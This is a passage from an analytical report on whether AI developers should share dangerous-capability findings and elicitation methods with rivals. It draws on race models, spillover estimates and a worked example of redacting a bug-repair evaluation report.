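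The set of examples can be small enough to pass on easily. Thangarajah and colleagues ran Z.ai's GLM-4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code to repair software and kept the 576 successful runs. They report that a model fine-tuned on such runs improved consistently in scaffolds it had not been trained in.

### The rival's own model and computing

Even a method that transfers perfectly doesn't make a weak model strong. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained ten points from Lin and colleagues' scaffold but still scored eight points below GPT-5.4 in the plain scaffold. In Huang and colleagues' test, the new scaffold took GLM-5 just past GPT-5.3-Codex's original score, but on 18 tasks that is close to a tie. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one software-repair scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. With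 Opus 4 or 4.5, scores ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6% across different scaffolds.

A model's size also limits how much it can learn from fine-tuning. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model, R1, to fine-tune smaller Qwen models. R1 scored 79.8% on a competition maths test. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

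A rival's gain also depends on how much computing power it has. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI points out that even if a company with little computing power understood a competitor's innovation on the day of release, it would still have to launch a new training run, taking perhaps three months. A scaffold avoids this delay because it needs no training run, but it may multiply the cost of every use, as Land's puzzle system did.

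The companies that a developer would most want to warn are also the best placed to use the method, because they are at the frontier and have strong models and large data centres.

### What rivals would find out anyway

The best-known case of independent discovery is step-by-step prompting, also called chain of thought. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the safety researcher Paul Christiano recalls that several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. He thinks several people also independently developed LangChain and AutoGPT, early software for building agents. He concludes that such ideas depend less on any one discoverer than people suppose. He also concludes that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are perhaps five to ten times the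 harm from speeding up progress, a ratio he calls a wild guess.

Christiano's example favours his argument, because anyone with access to GPT-3 could discover step-by-step prompting by experimenting with prompts, whereas nobody would find by chance a fine-tuning set that took specialists six months to write. The example also shows that a developer can know of an idea without benefiting from it. Christiano thinks step-by-step prompting failed to spread at first because few people could use GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. A rival may similarly have tried a method a year earlier and dropped it, and a report that it now works would still save time.

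Automatic search makes independent discovery more likely, at least for scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini in eleven different set-ups. All eleven raised the model's average score, which started at 48.8%, and the average gain was 27.5 points. With the best scaffold, the small model beat the full GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks, although a scaffold based on human ideas kept its lead on some tasks. Lin and colleagues' ten rounds took about 32 hours. But these searches need tasks with answers that a program can check. A rival that lacks good tests for a dangerous capability can't run the search, so getting the test items might save it more time than getting the scaffold.

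Rivals can also learn a good deal from publications and products. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that, for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, companies' scores with their own scaffolds are only 2 to 4% higher than the best open-source results. If that holds for tests of dangerous capabilities, a rival would gain little from the company's scaffold.

Announcing a result can also prompt others to imitate it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. Epoch AI repeats hearsay that Anthropic did so about two weeks after the announcement. Google DeepMind had described AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, only in outline, but a small academic team built a similar system within seven months. The team's system scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

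Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI, and notes that people also go from smaller laboratories to larger ones. It does not estimate how much know-how spreads this way.

A rival that trains on a competitor's outputs gets some of the capability without learning the method. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, compared with roughly 4 billion in the R1 examples above. It thinks training on outputs can make a developer's computing several times more effective, though it calls the evidence patchy. A rival can do this only after the competitor offers the model to customers, so a rival privately warned about an unreleased model would have no outputs to copy yet.

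### What the lag of open models measures

People often estimate how long an advance stays exclusive with a single number, which is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best models. Epoch AI calculated this lag for January to May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap is six months.

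Four months may be too low even as a general measure of the gap. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026 it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that an earlier analysis by the AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

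The lag between open and closed developers combines differences in computing, data, staff, methods and release dates, and a change in one can hide a change in another. None of these numbers therefore measures how long one method stays secret. Suppose an open developer learns a method on the day a closed competitor first uses it, then needs four months to train a model that can benefit. The lag is four months even though the method was never secret. Or suppose the closed company keeps a method to itself for two years, while open developers compensate with better data and by training on the company's model outputs. The lag could again be four months.

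The cyber lag also describes the wrong companies, because a frontier developer deciding whether to warn another wants to know how far behind that particular rival is. That gap might be two weeks on one task and a year on another. The cyber lag is still a useful check on claims that a single method would put a follower years ahead, since followers in that field have been catching up within months by one method or another.

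### Estimating the months saved

A rough estimate of spillover to one rival combines the three conditions:

months saved = q × (1 − k) × d

Here q is the chance that the method works for the rival, given its model and computing resources, k is the chance that the rival already has an equivalent method, and d is the number of months of work that the method would replace.

To take invented numbers, suppose there is a three in four chance that a method works for a rival and a one in three chance that the rival has an equivalent. Developing the method alone would take it eight months. Then:

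0.75 × 2/3 × 8 = 4 months

The rival has an even chance of saving eight months or nothing, which averages to four months. A developer worried about the worst case should plan for a saving of eight months.

With q and d unchanged, the estimate falls in a straight line as k rises:

| Chance that the rival has an equivalent (k) | Months saved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 |
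| 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 |

Guessing q and k separately would be a mistake because they tend to rise together. Many developers have had the chance to find a method that works on everyone's model. Step-by-step prompting works nearly everywhere, but every frontier company already has it, so the product is close to zero. A trick that exploits a quirk of one company's model may be unknown to other developers, but also useless to them. The estimate is largest for methods that transfer well and are hard to discover. A set of fine-tuning examples written by experts fits that description better than a prompt or most scaffolds. Strictly, q should be the chance that the method works for a rival that doesn't already have an equivalent.

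The experiments on scaffolds suggest that q is high, since all nine recipients improved, but that d is small. If a rival can run a search like Lin and colleagues', receiving the finished scaffold saves it about 32 hours of computing, plus the time needed to build the search program and the tests. Ordinary progress shortens d further. If a rival's next model will manage the task without the method in three months, learning the method saves at most three months, even if working it out would have taken eight.

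The hardest number to estimate is k. Companies don't publish lists of their unreleased methods, and a developer can't easily ask a competitor whether it has a particular method without describing it. In the example above, if the developer knows only that k is between one third and nine tenths, its warning could save the rival as much as four months or as little as two and a half weeks.

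## What sharing does to the race between developers

If sharing saves a rival months of work, the harm depends on what both developers do next. The rival might pause, or use the time to catch up. The developer that gave the warning might cut its own safety work once a competitor is close behind.

Most mathematical models of such races study what happens when competitors learn how far ahead the others are, rather than how they got there. Knowing a rival's position may change a developer's plans, but it doesn't let the developer do things it couldn't do before, as knowing the rival's method can. Both kinds of knowledge mattered in the race for the atomic bomb. American officials pressed on partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Soviet spies collected technical knowledge, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager,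 2023) cites an estimate that this probably sped up the Soviet programme by a year or two.

A warning about a threshold finding can reveal both where the discloser stands and how a rival could get there. Of the six levels of detail described earlier, levels 1 to 3 mostly reveal the discloser's position, and levels 5 and 6 reveal the method. The race models therefore apply fairly directly to a summary, but applying them to an elicitation method requires an added assumption about how much the method improves the rival.

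### Racing with a rival in view

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

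A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until these two are equal. Beyond that point the second team would rather overtake:

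s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, e, the leader can choose complete safety. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead halves to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

This model does not include spillover, because each team's capability is set by chance and then stays fixed. Halving the lead can stand in for a method that raised the second team's capability. The winner then becomes less careful, even though the second team still loses. If a trailing team's warning helps the leader instead, the lead widens and the winner becomes more careful. Helping a distant third team has no effect unless it moves into the top two.

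Sharing might also make the teams less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. By their formula, though, enmity has to fall in proportion to the lead to keep safety the same, so a method that halves the lead would have to halve enmity too, which is a lot to expect from sharing it once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. In this version, enmity halves if the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits.

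The same model can also isolate the effect of knowing where everyone stands. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger rises with what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but they qualify this later in the paper. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
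|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but a developer that has just tested its model can't return to ignorance. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, and which of them is safer depends on the setting. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the others are also weak. When both capabilities are known, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are.

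Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version of the race, between two states, luck matters too, and a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race, sets how much. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is:

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the state in front wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 88% of the time if m = 10.

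When luck helps decide the winner, developers are less tempted to cut corners, because doing so no longer guarantees a win. As a result, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, with enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness reaches m = 6. This switch may not matter much, because in a completely decisive race their model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues', whose formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both public and private knowledge at the same settings.

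The paper illustrates the model with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model awkwardly because American officials acted on a false estimate, while nobody in the model is deceived. It may still be a useful comparison for AI companies, because a rival that receives a warning it can't check might also speed up. That is one reason to include some evidence with the warning.

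Neither model shows whether the frontier AI race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high in the final stages of a race or in a well-established field, and low in a new field. A company could plausibly describe its own situation either way.

### When the laggard improves

A few models come closer to representing spillover by letting one competitor's position change. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and an outside party can make computing cheaper for one of them. This resembles sharing a method because the recipient gets more for its money, but a method improves performance directly and helps safety only if the recipient spends the savings on safety.

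The effect of helping the weaker developer depends on whether better performance makes a system harder to keep safe. Jensen and colleagues think it probably does, in which case narrowing the gap encourages both developers to cut corners. If it doesn't, the weaker developer can catch up without either becoming careless. A model that has become good at attacking computer systems is presumably harder to keep safe, since its developer now has to guard against theft and misuse that mattered less before.

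Closing the gap may also change whether the laggard uses a dangerous technology at all. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A method that let it catch up could therefore lead it to use a technology it would otherwise have avoided.

Sharing a method can shrink the discloser's lead without raising the frontier, the highest capability that any developer has. Suppose the discloser's model scores 80 on some test, a rival's scores 60, and the method would add 15 points to the rival's score. The rival reaches 75, so the frontier stays at 80 but the discloser's lead falls from 20 points to 5. If the rival had started at 70, it would reach 85, and sharing the method would raise the frontier and put the discloser behind.

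Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish the risk of advancing the frontier from the risk of helping one rival. They think cooperating on evaluations is unlikely to advance the frontier directly, because an evaluation measures a system without improving it, though a hard new test can become a target for developers. They worry more about helping one rival. They write that sharing elicitation techniques could be "particularly sensitive" because a rival can apply them directly to its own system. A numerical test for a dangerous capability also helps anyone trying to build that capability, since they can use it to measure their progress.

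Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to think step by step, which shows how a technique can raise capability but is no longer a secret. They are also writing about states, and their assessments are judgements; they did not measure how much any rival gained.

They do point to types of cooperation that carry less of this risk. Rivals could share software for running evaluations, such as the British government's Inspect, without sharing ways to bring out a model's best performance. They could also work on verification, which means confirming claims already made about a system. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. These were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A developer may similarly be able to explain how it contains a dangerous capability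 without explaining how it found it. It is harder to explain an elicitation method without spreading the capability, because the method's purpose is to produce that capability.

### Trading know-how for restraint

The sharing discussed so far required nothing of the recipient in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a deal in which the leader shares technology and the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful kind. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

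In the model, two states build up knowledge one discovery at a time. Research costs money, succeeds only sometimes, and occasionally causes an accident that hurts both states. A breakthrough would greatly benefit the state that reaches it first and harm the other, but neither knows how many discoveries away it is.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery that produces the breakthrough. If either side breaks its promise, the deal ends for good and both go back to competing. The laggard gains knowledge that the leader has already tested, and both sides face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

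Cash wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge. A leader paying in instalments would stop paying once it was too far ahead to fear the laggard. If it paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also extend the model to show that the deal can hold when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

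The gap between developers affects whether they keep racing. When ordinary advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out or accepts a deal. When ordinary advances are worth more and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, a deal may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides accept the deal if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard prefers its chances in the race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer thinks it worth paying.

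The model is a poor argument for sharing the method behind a threshold finding, even though it involves sharing know-how. In the model, the leader gradually shares older knowledge that it has shown to be safe, and can stop if the laggard cheats. An elicitation method for a newly discovered danger may be among the discloser's latest work, and once the rival has it, the discloser has nothing left to withhold. The discloser would follow the model more closely by offering a series of older, well-tested tools for as long as the rival keeps its own AI system on hold.

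Fudenberg and Koh ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) whether companies might hold back without any such trade. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". In their model, two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

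A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. If both race together, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Take the simplest case, where the firms start level with each other and with safety, and getting ahead of safety brings a constant risk λ. With future profits discounted at rate r, the value of each path, as a multiple of current profits, is:

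racing forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

keeping pace with safety: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Keeping pace is worth more than racing when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if racing would make profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, both firms do better by holding back when racing carries a risk above about 10% a year.

A joint slowdown can fail even when it would leave both firms better off, because a firm that breaks away while its rival holds back gains even more from its own progress. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with a form of pacing in which firms that are level wait for safety to catch up. At low risk, racing is stable, and the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate risk, either strategy is stable, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, only pacing is stable.

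They then suppose that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. Pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is probably the best argument for a prompt warning from any of these models. Such a warning requires only levels 1 to 3, because a rival needs to know how capable the other firm's unreleased model is, but not how the firm elicited the result.

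In this model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', capability never passes from one firm to the other. Danger also depends only on the more capable firm, so a trailing firm that catches up adds no direct risk. This second assumption may be reasonable for a disaster caused by the leading firm, but it is less reasonable for a capability such as hacking, where every company with the capability and poor safeguards is another place criminals can get it.

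### Whether better understanding outweighs extra speed

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for sharing more in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). As the previous section noted, he guessed that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He wrote the piece at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), which had just published test results without details of the agents it had tested. He thought ARC Evals should eventually publish much more.

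He mainly argues that people handle AI badly when they underestimate it. Developers may neglect security because they think their model isn't worth stealing, and governments respond to capabilities they can see. He guesses that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He expects sharing information about capabilities to do little harm because the people pushing hardest for progress already know what the models can do, so it mostly helps everyone else. He also thinks progress at the time came mainly from larger and more efficient models and depended little on detailed knowledge of their weaknesses.

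Christiano doesn't think that even faster progress is entirely a loss. If developers find the easy improvements to agents now, those improvements won't be there to find later, when AI is more dangerous and more money is chasing them. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day now, through better agents, slows it by half a day later. A day is also worth about twice as much later, he thinks, because researchers will then have powerful systems to study. In today's days, the result is:

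0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

On his central guess, the acceleration causes no net loss of time. But he would accept estimates of the time returned from 0 to 0.9 days. With the same doubling, the result ranges from a net loss of one day to a net gain of 0.8 days.

Christiano's argument covers much of what a threshold finding contains, but not a complete method. He defended releasing test tasks, results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and details of agent design that "may represent small improvements". He included the design details only because they are hard to separate from the results. A set of expert-written fine-tuning examples that produces a dangerous capability is neither small nor hard to leave out. One reader who reviewed the post went further than Christiano's list and concluded that it is fine to share any scaffolding, prompting or further training that elicits more capability.

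Christiano's ratio also can't show whether adding the complete method to a summary is worthwhile. Suppose the summary brings eight units of benefit and one of harm, while a report with the complete method brings nine units of benefit and three of harm. Publishing either is better than publishing nothing, but including the method adds only one unit of benefit and two of harm. Most of the benefits he describes come from knowing what a model can do, which a rival can learn from levels 1 to 4.

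The half-day estimate is probably out of date too. It assumes that agents had received far less investment than the models inside them, leaving easy improvements for later. Christiano explains in a footnote that areas with heavy investment would return less than nothing, since the average over all forms of progress must be zero. Companies have since worked heavily on scaffolds, so the time regained may be less than he guessed in 2023.

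One of his remarks does favour sharing news of a large gain. He writes that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, his position would become stronger, because the most important thing would be to notice this and slow the development of larger models. A developer that finds a method with a dramatic effect has noticed this, and has good reason to tell others, who can act on the news without having the method.

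### Months without safeguards

Suppose a developer can stay silent, send a summary or send the full method. One way to compare the options is to estimate how long a rival would have the dangerous capability without adequate safeguards:

expected months = (H − T + s)(1 − p)

H is the period the developer cares about, in months. T is when the rival would reach the capability unaided, and s is the number of months the disclosure saves the rival. The first bracket is therefore how long the rival would have the capability before the period ends. The chance that the rival pauses until it has safeguards is p.

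In a hypothetical case, a rival would reach the capability on its own in month 9 of a 12-month period. Sharing a summary saves the rival one month, because it then knows where to look, and gives a 50% chance of a pause. Sharing the full method saves it four months but is more convincing, so the chance of a pause rises to 65%.

| Option | Months saved (s) | Chance of a pause (p) | Expected months without safeguards |
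|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Summary | 1 | 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Full method | 4 | 0.65 | 7 × 0.35 = 2.45 |

Both disclosures are better than silence, and the summary is better than the full method. The full method would be better only if 7(1 − p) were less than 2, which means the chance of a pause, p, would have to exceed about 71%. It has to be much more persuasive than the summary because it adds three more months of spillover.

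The ranking changes with how soon the rival would have got there anyway. Keeping the other numbers the same gives:

| Unaided arrival (T) | Silence | Summary | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Month 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Month 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.45 |
| Month 11 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Month 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

If the rival is close behind, it will have the capability for most of the year whatever happens, so persuading it matters more than slowing it down. A warning may do more harm than good if the rival is far behind. The developer in the middle of the table has the hardest decision, and small errors in its guess about the rival could change which choice is best.

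The example favors warnings by assuming that a rival that receives no warning never adds safeguards. A competent company may well discover the danger in its own tests. If the chance of that is more than one in three, staying silent is better than sharing the summary in the original case.

It also treats the months saved and the chance of a pause as unrelated. Suppose instead that the four months are an average of eight and nothing, as in the previous section's example, and that the rival pauses half the time if the method works on its model and 80% of the time if it doesn't. The average chance of a pause is still 65%, but the expected exposure becomes:

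0.5 × (11 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (3 × 0.2) = 3.05 months

That is slightly worse than sharing nothing. The pattern is plausible because a rival that has just jumped ahead by eight months has more to lose by stopping, and because competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model have more reason to cut corners when the gap between them is small.

The formula leaves out the discloser's own behaviour. If the discloser responds to a shrinking lead by cutting its safety work, disclosing the full method does more harm than the table shows. The formula also counts only one capability, although a method that helps with other tasks could bring forward the rival's next dangerous model. It treats weak and strong safeguards alike, and gives a month of moderate danger the same weight as a month of extreme danger.

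Most developers have more than one rival. If three rivals decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses to pause is about 88% if they receive a summary and 73% if they receive the full method. But a rival that refuses reaches the capability in month 5 if it has the full method, compared with month 8 if it has a summary.

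## Redacting the method from the report

A developer that redacts a report removes some details, hoping to leave its rival enough evidence to believe the warning but too little to repeat the result. In the previous section's example, where the rival would have reached the capability unaided in month 9, a summary left an expected two months without safeguards. Suppose a redacted report is more convincing and raises the chance of a pause from 50% to 60%. It does better than the summary only if it saves the rival less than two months, because a saving of two months would again leave an expected (3 + 2) × 0.4 = 2 months without safeguards. The full method saved four months, so the developer has to find the details that account for most of that saving, and they may be scattered throughout the report.

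### Redacting a report step by step

The bug-repair test can serve as a harmless example again. Suppose the developer's full report, with invented figures, reads as follows:

> The model repaired 140 of 200 bugs from public projects, including 66 of 70 memory errors. It had a command line but no internet access. We allowed two hours and ten attempts per bug, at $4 per attempt. Its tools were a debugger, a program runner and a search engine for past repairs. We prompted it to diagnose each bug before making any change, and the scaffold reran the program after each change. We fine-tuned the model on 3,000 past repairs of memory errors, each with an engineer's notes on the cause. An earlier version repaired 90 of the 200 bugs, including 20 memory errors, at the same cost per attempt. Two engineers and six annotators worked on the method for five weeks.

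The developer first sorts these items into the six levels of detail described in the first section. Items at the same level can still differ in how much they would teach a rival. The prompt and the fine-tuning are both level 5, but most developers already prompt for a diagnosis first, while the annotated repairs used in the fine-tuning took eight people five weeks to produce. So to decide what to remove, the developer also has to judge whether each item would work on this particular rival's model, whether the rival already has an equivalent, and how long the rival would take to develop one.

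Each item can then be kept, removed or made vaguer. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests blurring an elicitation method by giving the hours of work that went into it or by naming a general principle such as tool use. For sensitive test questions, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends describing how evaluators created and checked the dataset, possibly with made-up examples. The network, whose members include government AI-testing bodies, wrote this advice mainly to keep dangerous content away from the public. The advice may work less well against a rival developer, which can hire its own experts and may gain more from knowing how to build a dataset than from any single question in it.

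| Item | Level | What a rival would learn | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 bugs repaired | 3 | How strong the capability is | Keep |
| Two hours and ten attempts per bug | 4 | How to interpret the score | Keep |
| Prompt for a diagnosis; rerunning the program | 5 | Little, since most developers do both | Keep |
| $4 per attempt | 4 | How much computing the method needs | Blur: "under $10,000 for the whole test" |
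| List of tools | 5 | Where the training examples may have come from | Blur: "programming and search tools" |
| Fine-tuning on annotated repairs | 5 | The costliest part of the method | Blur: "we fine-tuned the model" |
| Staff and time | 5 | That annotators wrote some of the data | Blur: "about 40 person-weeks" |
| Scores by type of bug | 3 | What the training examples covered | Remove |
| The earlier version's score | 3 | How much the method added | Remove |

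Next, the developer reads what is left as its rival would. AAIMES Network asks evaluators who handle adversarial tests to analyse what a reader could infer from the information they share. In the example, suppose an editor had deleted only the sentence about fine-tuning. The rival would see that 50 more repairs came at the same cost per attempt, so the developer hadn't simply bought more computing. The prompt and scaffold are ordinary, which leaves training as the likely cause. Of the 50 extra repairs, 46 were memory errors, so the training examples probably covered those. The rival could also get an idea of how the developer made the examples from the annotators and the search engine for past repairs. A competent rival could reconstruct the outline of the method in an afternoon, although not the 3,000 examples.

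Removing the earlier score and the breakdown by type of bug stops most of this reasoning, but it also removes useful evidence. If the rival tests its own model in a plain set-up and gets 85, it won't know that the discloser's model once got 90 in similar conditions. It might conclude that its model is safely behind, when the two models are about equal and only the discloser's has had the fine-tuning.

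This loss of reproducibility is the main drawback of redaction, and blurring details reduces the loss more than deleting them does. A rival that reads "about 40 person-weeks" and "we fine-tuned the model" knows that two days of trying prompts isn't an adequate test. If the fine-tuning only elicited an existing skill, the rival can write its own examples and check the finding without the originals. If it taught a new skill, withholding the examples gives a lot of protection but leaves the rival unable to check the finding. There may be no version of the report that lets a rival repeat the test without also letting it acquire the capability.

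The developer should record a reason for each redaction, such as "training examples blurred because a rival could train on similar ones; reconsider in six months". The wording needs care, because a reason like "removed because our annotation method is new" would show a rival which part of the method to investigate.

### Whether fine-tuning belongs in the report

Two proposals from 2024 disagree about how much of the elicitation method other developers should see. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, April 2024) suggests that developers report different information to governments, other developers and independent experts. In its biosecurity examples, all three groups receive details of scaffolding and fine-tuning methods. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, published in June, partly bases its list of what to report on that paper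 but would leave fine-tuning techniques out of reports altogether.

| Information | *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities and their results | In the report | Government, other developers, experts |
| Scaffolding used in evaluations | Not mentioned in either of its lists | Government, other developers, experts (biosecurity) |
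| Fine-tuning | Left out | Government, other developers, experts (biosecurity evaluations) |
| Architecture, training data and training techniques | Left out | Government only |
| Computing used in training | In the report | Government only |

Leaving out fine-tuning protects the part of a method that would probably save a rival the most. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* excludes the four items because they are commercially sensitive and malicious actors might steal them to build competing systems. It doesn't consider what a legitimate recipient might do with them.

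A ban on the whole subject also hides information about severity. Suppose the dangerous capability appeared after training on only 50 ordinary examples. Anyone who stole the model could then bring out the capability easily, and a rival needs to know this when deciding how closely to guard its own model. The rival would learn very little from the number of examples about how to choose them. A better rule would let the developer say how much fine-tuning the capability took while withholding the examples and how it made them.

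*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* doesn't mention scaffolding, but it calls for a full accounting of evaluations, which might well include the scaffold. This omission is less of a problem for spillover than it looks, because disclosing a scaffold may not save a rival much work unless the rival lacks the test items it would need to find its own by automatic search.

Kolt and colleagues' proposal gives rivals a better chance of repeating a test, and therefore of trusting it, but it may also reveal the method. In their biosecurity examples, "methods to optimize for particular biological capabilities" go to government alone, while fine-tuning methods used in an evaluation go to other developers too. A developer that fine-tuned a model to see how well it could do in biology could plausibly put that work in either category. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap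 and don't offer a precise way to separate them. They also want developers to document evaluation results together with the "underlying code and data". If other developers received that too, the report would reach level 6.

A reciprocity rule gives information only to developers that contribute some, which stops companies from collecting warnings without sharing their own. It does less to limit spillover, because a company could contribute a minor incident and receive a valuable method in return. The rule also favours active developers of frontier models, who are most able to use such a method.

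### Rivals as trusted recipients

The Frontier Model Forum takes a position between the two proposals. Its undated brief reflects preliminary thinking among its member companies and covers only biological evaluations. It sorts information into three tiers:

- Tier 1 is for the public. It includes the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. A report on a private benchmark would also give one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.
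- Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. They may see full descriptions of the threat, detailed evaluation methods and details of "model enhancements" such as scaffolding and fine-tuning.
- Tier 3 stays with those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer and, where appropriate, a government agency. It covers training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses that someone could exploit.

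The brief aims to prevent misuse by the public, so it treats another developer as a safe recipient. But Tier 2 risks spillover because it sends the elicitation method to the companies that could gain most from it. The limit on detail provides some protection, since the tier table allows only "high-level" enhancements and a footnote would keep further detail within trusted networks or private. The specific training data stays in Tier 3, so a rival would probably learn that fine-tuning mattered without receiving the examples.

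Many experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum thought developers should publish their enhancements, but there was too little consensus to put enhancements in Tier 1. Some also wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less dangerous if it's true. But when a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish only the overall level of risk and keep most of the potentially harmful information private. The public would see least in this case, and the brief doesn't specify how much less other developers should see.

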